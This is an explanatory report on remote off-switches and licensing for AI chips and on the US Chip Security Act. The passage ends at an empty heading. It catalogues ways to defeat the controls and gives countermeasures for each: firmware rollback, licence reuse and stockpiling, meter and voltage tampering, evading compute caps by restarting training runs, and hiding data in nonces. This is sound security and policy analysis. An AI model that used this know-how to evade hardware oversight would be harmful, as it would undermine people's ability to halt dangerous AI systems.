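| Weakness | Consequence | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or older firmware | The chip does not check licences | Secure boot and rollback protection, with attestation to confirm the minimum version |
| Reuse of a licence | One licence runs a chip indefinitely | A permanent record of used licences |
| One licence on many chips | One approval runs a whole cluster | A device number that the owner cannot change |
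| Tampering with the meter | The chip does more work than the licence allows | Several meters, and loss of the remaining allowance if they disagree |
| Avoiding the usage checks | The chip runs past zero | Checks tied to operations that the chip must perform often |
| Disabling the halt | The chip runs past zero | Depends on how the halt works |
| Leak of a signing key | Anyone with the key can issue licences or firmware | Signatures from several regulators, and close protection of the maker's key |
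| Stockpiling | The chip keeps running after the regulator stops issuing licences | Proof that the chip has used its earlier licences before it gets more |

Petrie worries most about attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. Exploiting a software flaw is the clearest example. Owners of AI chips could stay on a flawed firmware release after Nvidia had fixed the flaw, just as people kept the driver that accidentally removed Nvidia's mining limit. They would need no laboratory, and once someone had found the flaw, the cost per chip would be close to nothing.

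Tampering with the meter or the halt would usually require physical access and might need expensive equipment. Petrie expects such attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but he gives no costs or success rates. He offers no general defence for the halt, saying only that it depends on the implementation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low. In 2025 Petrie wrote that his firmware design could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure.

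Some of the countermeasures could also hurt honest owners. If two meters disagree because one is faulty, the chip discards an allowance its owner was entitled to. This would probably happen from time to time in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, so the operator would need a quick way to get replacement licences.

### A hundred fuses for five years

The record of used licences is hard to protect. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, an owner may be able to restore an earlier copy and reuse a licence. Signing the record does not prevent this, because the earlier copy also has a valid signature. Petrie prefers to have the chip blow one fuse for each licence used.

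Existing chips may have few fuses to spare. Petrie guesses at tens or hundreds of unused bits. If 100 are free and the chip has to last five years, each licence must cover

5 × 365 / 100 ≈ 18 days

A licence of about 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts 18 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, so a regulator who decides to stop the chip just after a new licence has started will have to wait 18 days. The 6.8-day sample licence would need about 268 fuses over five years. A newly designed chip could have more fuses, and Petrie's 2025 paper allows 2,000 for daily licences over the same period.

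Restarts make the shortage worse because each one ends the current licence early. If the owner restarts the chip once a month, the chip uses one full 18-day licence and part of a second every month, so it runs out of fuses after 50 months, ten months too soon. It would then have to stop for good or accept licences it could no longer record.

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes the method he later adopted for his hardware design, in which the regulator signs a new nonce each time the chip starts. This uses no fuses, so permissions can last for short periods. However, if the power fails at a data centre, every chip there needs a new signature before it can work again, so the data centre has to be able to reach the regulator. Chips with stored licences could restart immediately.

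### Faster shutdown, less time for repairs

A chip gets no new licence if the licensing server breaks or a regulator withholds it, so any grace period for repairs also lets a banned user keep working.

Suppose each renewal lets the chip run for a period V from that moment, and the regulator renews the licence every R, where R is no longer than V. If the regulator decides to stop the chip by withholding renewal, the chip will stop after between V − R and V. The delay is V if the regulator makes that decision just after a renewal, and V − R if it does so just before the next one, when the chip has already used R of its permitted time.

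The same calculation applies if the licensing system fails. In the worst case it fails just before a renewal, and users have V − R before their chips stop. This gives

longest time to stop a chip = shortest time until an outage stops it + R

Renewing licences more often brings the time a regulator must allow for stopping a chip closer to the length of outage that users can always survive, but can never make it shorter. For example, if users must always be able to survive a six-day outage, the regulator cannot count on stopping a chip in less than six days.

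| Permission after each renewal (V) | Time between renewals (R) | Longest time to stop a chip | Outage that users always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 18 days | 18 days | 18 days | None |
| 25 days | 18 days | 25 days | 7 days |

The last two rows describe the chip with 100 fuses. If each 18-day licence arrives just as the previous one ends, a server failure at that moment stops the chip. Delivering each licence a week early gives the operator a week to deal with a failure, but the chip may then be licensed to run for another 25 days when the regulator decides to stop it.

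These figures assume that the chip runs continuously at a constant speed and that its owner has no other licences. An owner with five spare copies of Petrie's sample licence, each with its own number, could run the chip for another 34 days.

How long a licence should last depends on the purpose of the switch. A delay of 25 days is acceptable for smuggling, because it is less than 1.5% of a chip's five-year working life. It might also be short enough to interrupt a training run of several months. A regulator who needed to stop an AI system that was already attacking other computers could not wait even a day. But chips with one-day licences would stop working long before engineers had repaired a failure like the one at Viasat, which left some customers offline for more than two months.

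O'Gara and colleagues list the size of each licence as an open question, and note that smaller licences would make owners renew more often. A regulator could give trusted operators long licences and use short ones where theft or smuggling is more likely. Honest customers in those places would have a less reliable product, and some might look for another supplier. Backup servers would make outages rarer for everyone, but if every server failed, the chips would still stop when their licences ran out.

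### Who signs and who delivers

CNAS leaves open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew licences, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a national regulator or a treaty body. Petrie argues against letting chip makers decide, because they have a conflict of interest. For example, a company might approve a questionable customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal.

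He would instead divide the work between the regulator and the chip maker. Owners would send the regulator their chips' device numbers and, if the rules required it, their own identity and the chips' location and purpose. The regulator would decide which licences to grant and sign them. The chip maker would deliver them through its existing servers, so the regulator would not have to run a worldwide distribution network. Without the regulator's key, the maker could not approve a licence by accident, but it could accidentally stop deliveries, and a long enough server failure would stop customers' chips.

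In Petrie's firmware design, the licence-signing key is only partly what *Resourced Authority* calls "the locus of governance authority". The regulator's public key is inside firmware that the chip maker signs, so the maker could release a version with a different key or no licence check. A government could order the maker to do this, and someone who stole the firmware-signing key could do it themselves. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would not prevent any of this.

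One advantage of keeping the public key in firmware is that the maker can replace the key with an update if the regulator's private key leaks, which is impossible when the public key is fixed in the silicon. Owners who were benefiting from the leak would refuse the update, but everyone else's chips would again accept only genuine licences.

The chip could also limit the damage from a bad decision by the regulator. *Resourced Authority* proposes fixing a maximum licence size in the hardware. Without this limit, a single very large licence, signed by mistake or under pressure, could unlock a chip for the rest of its life.

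The regulator also has to know whether licence applications are true. A front company could smuggle its chips abroad and keep applying as if they were still in the declared building. With licences lasting 6.8 days, it would have to repeat the lie about 54 times a year, but this would take little effort if renewal were automatic. Petrie therefore recommends unannounced inspections, after which the regulator could refuse licences for any missing chips. CNAS also considers it necessary to inspect sites and record who owns each chip.

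Some data centres that handle secret work are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Their operators could send the regulator a list of device numbers by email or through a website, and carry the licences in on a storage device. At 500 bytes each, licences for 10,000 chips would take up only 5 megabytes. Nothing would have to leave the site at each renewal, because the regulator would already know the device numbers and could number the licences in advance.

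An operator might prefer to collect three months of licences at a time, but then the regulator might need three months to stop the chips. Petrie's defence against stockpiling is also awkward for secret sites, because it requires signed reports from the chips showing that they have used their earlier licences. Someone would have to carry those reports off the site, which its security rules might forbid.

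## Off-switches built into the silicon

In Petrie's 2024 firmware scheme, one program on each chip checks the licences, so one flaw in that program could unlock every chip that runs it. A year later Petrie proposed building the check into the chip's circuits and repeating it thousands of times. An attacker usually needs only one weakness to break into a computer, but Petrie hopes this design would force a thief to defeat thousands of checks without damaging the rest of the chip.

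### One block among thousands

Petrie calls each lock a security block, a small circuit with its own random number generator, signature checker and counter. The block also does a simple job the chip needs for ordinary work. For example, it might route data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the block stops, the data doesn't arrive and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

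Each block acts as a separate dead man's switch. It generates a random 128-bit nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority, which returns a licence for each block. The controller passes each licence to its block, which checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block works until its allowance runs out.

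An intruder who took over the controller could stop the chip by withholding licences, but could not forge them, because the blocks check every signature themselves.

The signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The other parts are much smaller, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add

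10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The blocks would take up little space, but designers would have to fit them into a crowded layout without slowing the chip. Petrie suggests putting them where signals arrive earlier than needed.

To estimate how likely a nonce is to repeat, Petrie assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years. That makes

10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences

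The paper gives 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is ten times too high for these numbers, though about right for chips with 10,000 blocks. The mistake doesn't matter, because the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> with the higher figure and 1 in 10<sup>26</sup> with the lower.

A more realistic danger is that someone tampers with the generator to make its numbers predictable. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness. Some blocks could also avoid randomness by making each nonce from their serial number and a count of the licences they have used.

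### Defeating ten thousand locks

A laboratory can use a focused ion beam to cut and join the wires in a finished chip. Petrie expects this to be very hard on AI chips, whose features are smaller than most such machines can resolve. He also proposes placing the security circuits beside the logic they control, so that a slip would ruin the chip.

Suppose an attacker has become so skilled that 99.99% of his edits succeed, and that he needs one edit for each of 10,000 blocks. The chance that he finishes a chip without a mistake is

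0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 37%

He would therefore ruin nearly two of every three chips. If each edit took ten minutes, each chip would need 69 days of machine time. These figures are invented, but they show how repetition makes an attack harder when it has to deal with each block separately.

Because the blocks share a power supply, an attacker who briefly disturbs its voltage could make many of them skip a check at once. Petrie proposes having the blocks run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't affect them all, and adding detectors that reset the allowance. An attacker could also write software that uses only the parts of the chip without blocks. To prevent this, auditors would have to confirm that every path through the chip passes through several blocks. Petrie analyses these attacks on paper and does not report building or testing a block.

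Repeating the block 10,000 times doesn't protect against a stolen signing key if every copy accepts signatures from that key, because the thief can then open them all. A mathematical weakness in the signature method would also let an attacker open every block, and a large quantum computer might exploit such a weakness.

Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Others would share a secret key with the authority, which would have to store a key for every such block, much as Clipper's escrow agents stored unit keys.

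A third kind would use no cryptography. Each block would hold 10,000 secret bits, and the authority would keep a copy. Each request would be for the bits at 50 random positions, which a valid licence would have to contain. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An owner who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next request and would have to guess the rest. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) possibilities would take about a year if the block allowed one guess a second. This estimate may be optimistic, because some requests would happen to be mostly for bits the owner had already seen. Such blocks are much weaker than ones that check signatures, but a thief who had stolen the signing key would still have to get past them.

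### One processor in a sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor concentrates control in one place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting it on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip, where it could inspect or block the data without relying on the chip to report accurately.

They think the most promising part for an outside company to modify is the network card, which carries data between a server and the rest of the data centre. Operators can already replace it with another company's card. However, chips in the same server or rack also exchange data over faster links that bypass it, so a lock on the network card would probably stop large clusters but leave smaller groups of chips working.

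A guarantee processor could also stop one kind of work and allow the rest, such as by halting any training run that exceeded a set number of calculations. Each processor would keep a record of the calculations behind its chip's data and attach that record to any data sent to another chip. The record has to list each chip's contribution separately so that no calculations are counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the record held only a total, A's processor would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries would let it count A's 2,000 once and get the correct total of 3,000.

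Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a developer could evade the limit by stopping a run and feeding the half-trained model into a "new" run as ordinary data. They suggest the processor could hold back large amounts of unexplained data for months. At 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per run and three months between runs, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take about two and a half years. Honest developers with new data would also have to wait or get an auditor's approval.

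All of this depends on the enclosure around the two processors. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering may be enough against an owner who fears inspectors. For other owners, Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that disables the chip before the owner can reach the controls. A fine conductive mesh in its walls would detect cuts and drilling, and other sensors would detect lasers and changes in voltage or temperature. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off.

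Researchers have considered three ways to destroy the chip. Capacitors could send a damaging surge through it without any change to its design. A new chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, which are links that a high voltage permanently connects. Triggering them would stop the chip from working. The most experimental option is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

### Heat, repairs and strong attackers

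The enclosure has to keep probes out but let heat escape, and a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing cooling air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. In a liquid-cooled machine, the coolant could stay inside the enclosure and transfer its heat at the wall.

Repairs may be a bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. For security, nobody should open an enclosure after it leaves the factory, so each failed part inside would mean losing a chip or switching to a spare. Enclosing a whole rack would make the design simpler, but more parts could then fail inside, and a thief who opened one enclosure would get many chips.

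Companies already sell small security processors in enclosures that respond to tampering. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under the American standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they couldn't estimate the cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against governments among the unsolved problems.

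According to Ansari, a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than security blocks spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them. But the processor is a single point of failure, while an attacker would have to defeat many separate blocks. A chip could combine the blocks with a protective enclosure, which Petrie lists among the possible defences for his design. A thief would then have to open the enclosure without triggering it and still defeat the blocks inside, but the buyer would have to accept the false alarms and repair problems of both.

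### How soon they could exist

In April 2026 Ansari rated both designs "requires R&D", the third of his four readiness levels, which means that neither had a working prototype. He rated schemes that require several parties to approve a training run "speculative", the lowest level. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. It could help a guarantee processor check what a chip is doing, but power measurements alone do not lock a chip or protect it from tampering.

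Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if the makers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, they would finish around the end of 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2033. Petrie expects security blocks to take years as well.

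Petrie and Aarne wanted hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished building the next large data centres. They therefore proposed an outside project, costing $10 million to $100 million, to add guarantee processors to existing machines. The project would aim for enclosures that show tampering, and for deployment in two to four years if the parts proved easy to fit. The added hardware could help inspectors catch cheating, but it would be a weak off-switch against an owner who didn't mind getting caught.

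### When a lock fails by itself

Thousands of locks make it harder to run a chip without permission, but they also provide thousands of places where a fault could stop it. Suppose every block has to work, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly staying locked. On a chip with 10,000 blocks, the chance of at least one such fault is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

About a tenth of the chips would fail, although each block is very reliable. These numbers are also invented. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million per block would reduce the loss to 0.1%.

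Petrie replies that chip makers already deal with faults in the many other ready-made circuits they use, and that the same methods would work here. This is a good answer for faults present when the chip leaves the factory, because makers test every chip and often sell one with a few faulty cores switched off.

Designers could also let the chip work around a few dead blocks. In the example, about 0.5% of chips would have more than one dead block, and only about 1 in 6,500 more than two. A chip that tolerated two would be far more reliable, and an attacker would still have to defeat 9,998 locks. Designers would have to build this tolerance into the wiring, because if a command could declare a block faulty and bypass it, an attacker would try to send that command to every block.

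Factory tests are less useful against faults that develop as a hot chip ages, and they could miss a design mistake that appears only after, say, a year of renewals. The calculation above assumes that blocks fail independently, but a design mistake would affect all of them together, as Infineon's did on a billion security chips. Mixing several kinds of block wouldn't prevent the resulting shutdown, because the chip would need every block to work. No update could repair the circuits, so the owner would have to replace the chip. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software would be easier to fix if the part that accepts updates still worked.

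### A key that nobody can replace

Petrie puts the public key in the blocks' wiring so that nobody can change it after manufacture. This also means nobody can replace it if the authority's private key leaks. A thief could then sign licences for every chip that carries that public key until the chips wore out. If the authority lost its private key instead, the chips would use up their remaining allowances and stop permanently.

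Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a stolen or lost key. If a million chips were split into ten equal batches, the theft of one key would free 100,000 chips, and the loss of one would stop the same number. However, the authority would have to guard ten keys, and any one of them might be enough for a smuggler.

Chipmakers could wire a spare public key into the chips and keep its private key in a vault. If the authority lost the main private key, it could sign with the spare, and the chips would keep working. The spare would not help if someone stole the main key, because the chips would still accept the thief's signatures.

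Petrie recommends protecting the keys with hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key) and strict limits on who can enter the building. He also suggests encrypted backups in several places, in case someone tries to destroy every copy.

The keys would be hard to keep locked away, because the authority would use them constantly. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 every second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, they would need ten times as many. The authority could sign one summary of all the nonces from a chip, but each block would then need extra circuits to check that the summary included its own nonce. Otherwise the authority would need a large, always-on signing service, which is harder to protect than a key in a safe.

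### Three signatures out of five

Several parties could each hold a key, with the chip accepting a licence only if enough of them had signed it. If there are n parties and the chip needs k signatures, a thief has to steal k keys. The chips stop if so many parties refuse or lose their keys that fewer than k remain, which takes

n − k + 1 refusals or losses

The table also gives the chance of each outcome if every key has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss during the chips' lifetime.

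| Signatures needed | Keys a thief needs | Refusals or losses that stop every chip | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that losses stop every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

The number of keys a thief must steal and the number that must be lost to stop the chips always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of keys. With five parties, any rule that makes theft harder therefore makes it easier to stop the chips. Requiring three of the five keys still protects against both much better than relying on a single key. The very small chances of either happening assume that the keys fail independently, which would not be true if all five parties bought the same security module and it had a flaw.

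Governments might also have political reasons for choosing how many signatures a licence needs. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need a signature from any one government in a group, from a majority, or from all of them. If one signature is enough, no government can disable another's chips unless all the others also refuse to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends this rule as a protection against abuse. But it would be useless against smuggling if a member of the group wanted the chips, because that member could license them itself.

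If all the governments must sign, each knows that a chip can't run legitimately without its consent. This could help when a country reports that some of its chips are missing and others suspect it has hidden them. Any suspicious government could refuse to license those chips, which would make them useless if the switch worked. But any government could also use this power to stop every chip during a trade dispute.

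*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a compromise for the guarantee processor's rules. Each set of rules would expire after about three months, and a new set would need every government's signature. If the governments couldn't agree, a majority could extend the existing set. With five governments, any one could block a new rule, but three would have to refuse an extension for the current rules to expire and the chips to stop.

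This would protect users from one uncooperative government, but rule changes and security fixes would arrive in the same signed firmware, so a government exploiting a flaw could veto the repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update, so a majority might be enough to approve security fixes. Somebody would then have to check that no fix contained a hidden rule change.

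Another way to limit the governments' power is to let the chips do some work without any licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing small clusters, or specific programs the authorities have approved as safe. A company whose licences stopped could then keep serving customers with an approved AI model but couldn't train a large new one. But nobody could force owners to update this permanent allowance, so if someone found a way to link many small clusters into a large one, owners who benefited could keep using that method.

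### Getting nonces out and licences in

If a cable is cut, the operator has until the current licences run out to restore the connection or switch to a satellite link or a storage device, as Petrie suggests. A power cut is more urgent because it resets every allowance to zero. A data centre with 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would need 100 million new licences before it could resume normal work. At 64 bytes per signature, they would take up 6.4 gigabytes, which would fit easily on a storage device that someone would have to deliver.

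The nonces also have to leave the data centre. Petrie estimates that this means sending about 10 kilobytes per chip, and acknowledges that it may worry operators of data centres without outside connections. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 kilobytes would cover only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

Encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so an operator couldn't tell whether a corrupted chip was sending out secrets in place of nonces. An encryption key would fit in two nonces, but a large AI model would take much longer to steal. Even if 10,000 chips all took part, each renewal would carry only 1.6 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would take more than 600 renewals.

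Blocks that use a serial number and a count could reduce this risk, because the operator could work out each nonce in advance and check that the chip had sent nothing else. The blocks would have to record the count permanently with antifuses, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the voltage source that writes them.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. It could deliver licences to a guarantee processor that has its own clock or cycle counter, because the processor would not need to send anything out. It would not be enough for a design that uses random nonces, because the processor would have to send each nonce to the authority before the authority could sign a licence.

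### Tampering at the factory

Someone involved in designing or making the chips could secretly weaken the locks. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it. This should work best against a change made to every chip, since every chip sampled would contain it. If only 1% of chips had been altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 per chip, that would destroy $9 million of hardware, and the inspectors would still have to notice the change among the 80 billion transistors on a chip.

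Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that rival governments could compare it with the finished hardware. They also consider using three processors from different makers and following the majority. A maker that secretly weakened one processor could not approve forbidden work on its own. But Petrie and Aarne caution that extra processors might make sabotage easier, because one compromised processor might be enough to disrupt the chip.

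Security blocks have a similar weakness. A saboteur at the factory might need to alter only one block to make a chip stop on a chosen date, though he would have to weaken nearly all of them to let it run without permission.

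## The Chip Security Act and the dispute between Nvidia, Washington and Beijing

American law does not yet require AI chips to have an off-switch. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would only require a way to check that exported chips have not gone to forbidden countries. Its first version could have led to further requirements, and opponents have attacked the bill over remote shutdown as well as tracking.

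### From the first bill to the committee vote

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. His cosponsors included Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist. The *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip sent abroad. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

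Commerce would then have had a year to study stronger measures, including checks on what a chip was computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. It would have had to require any measure it judged appropriate within two more years. The bill did not use the words "kill switch", but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* read this clause as covering both kill switches and deliberate slowing. That is a fair reading, since stopping a chip is an extreme way to modify its functionality. Commerce could also have chosen measures to serve any foreign-policy objective it considered appropriate, even if they did not help to catch smugglers.

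A revised draft dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), softened the bill by extending the first deadline to a year and letting audits count as a security mechanism. It also added that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so Commerce could carry out the act without putting a tracker on any chip. The estimate assumes ten extra employees at Commerce, at a cost of $12 million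 through 2031.

In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the House version of the annual defence bill. Its text was softer than the committee's March version in at least one respect. The March passage that Rehman quotes required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report suspected diversion, but the June text only allowed the rule to include one.

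| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on each exported chip | A reliable way to check for diversion, which may be an audit |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting suspected diversion | Compulsory for licensed exporters | Commerce may require it |
| Study of remote disabling | Compulsory, as a way to modify a chip's functionality | Not mentioned, but Commerce may study any method it considers appropriate |
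| Stronger measures that Commerce judges appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned by name | Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require one |

### Does the text forbid a kill switch?

The last row of the table is narrower than it may look. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as an instruction to require one, and does not prohibit Commerce from doing so.

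Commerce could try to use this gap. Its later studies must examine any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and it may then require "enhanced" mechanisms. It could argue that it had chosen to require an off-switch without being directed to. A chip maker that sued would reply that Congress had said it did not intend kill switches and had told Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. The chip maker might well win, but a plain ban would have settled the matter. Another clause leaves Commerce's powers under other export laws unchanged.

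The June text therefore neither requires nor expressly forbids remote disabling. It no longer orders a study of it, but doesn't prevent one.

Any stronger measure would also take years. Commerce would have two years to finish its first study of enhancements and another two to require them, so if the act became law in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training and supports the bill's aims, considers even the one-year deadline for basic checks far too long.

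### Into the defence bill

The Chip Security Act has advanced as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November 2026 the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had not endorsed any of the three.

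Foster said a scandal at Nvidia then increased his colleagues' support for the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. He had admitted a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

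In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last congressional leader to approve adding the bills. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the three bills had changed little. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to vote on it, so the wording on kill switches could differ from the June version. However, Eastland describes the act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which matches the earlier versions.

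### The case for checking exports

The sponsors' best evidence comes from prosecutions. In March 2026, a week before the committee's vote, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One of them was a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the co-founder's indictment gave the bill new urgency. These are accusations, but they suggest that some smuggling is organised on a large scale.

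The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An inspector who counted servers and read their labels might have been fooled. A signed, timed reply from a chip would have been much harder to fake, because a dummy server has no genuine key. The bill accepts audits in place of such replies. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a dishonest owner might have time to prepare.

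The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had. Even if that is true, 140,000 chips would be enough for almost nine clusters like the one Meta used to train Llama 3. Nvidia has also been wrong about smuggling before. Until prosecutors brought smuggling cases in 2025, Huang and the company argued that no such smuggling was taking place, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

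Supporters also argue that checks would help American companies sell more chips. If Commerce can't tell where chips go, it may block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common. On 17 November 2026, Commerce announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. With reliable checks, it might have allowed sales to honest companies there. In a letter that NBC News saw in June, some companies told congressional leaders that stronger verification would bring faster export approvals and access to new markets. Huizenga's June text requires Commerce to recommend where export rules could be relaxed for chips with security mechanisms, but does not require it to relax them.

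### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Other trade groups wanted companies to validate the technology worldwide before any law required it. Their concern is reasonable, because a check that works on a few chips in a laboratory may raise thousands of false alarms on millions of chips behind firewalls and unreliable connections. But as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund objects, nobody can validate a system worldwide without first deploying it worldwide. Deploying the system in stages, starting with large cloud companies and accepting audits elsewhere, would avoid this problem.

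Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia took a different view in private. In technical discussions, he said, the company's representatives responded that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not reply to the magazine's request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. His account also doesn't make clear exactly what Nvidia thought it could do.

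Better evidence comes from what companies have built. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could detect which country a chip was in, Infobae reports. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used a similar system to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The data would be available for US government audits, Eastland reports.

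This makes it hard for the industry to maintain that tracking can't work at all. But cooperation by neoclouds won't show whether it works against a determined smuggler. The bill partly accounts for this by requiring Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the stronger mechanisms at scale.

The fact sheet claims that timed signals could locate a chip to within about 50 miles. In fibre, that would require a round trip of at most 0.8 milliseconds, excluding processing time, so the chip would need a trusted server nearby and a very direct connection. It is often easier to check which country a chip is in, except near a border.

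### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

In a 2025 statement, Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It advocates defence in depth, or several layers of protection, so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. A universal off-switch would add such a flaw if one stolen key could stop every chip. Nvidia also compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

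The statement lists uses of Nvidia GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles. A mistaken shutdown in some of these could kill people. But the June version of the Chip Security Act covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, which would exclude most of the items on the list. It would still cover supercomputers and AI data centres, where a mistaken shutdown could interrupt hospitals or banks that rent computing power.

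Trade groups also say mandatory tracking would discourage foreign customers and shift sales to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The effect would depend on how good the competing chips were and whether other suppliers could deliver enough of them. The June text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other export powers have not solved the problem.

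### Beijing and the H20

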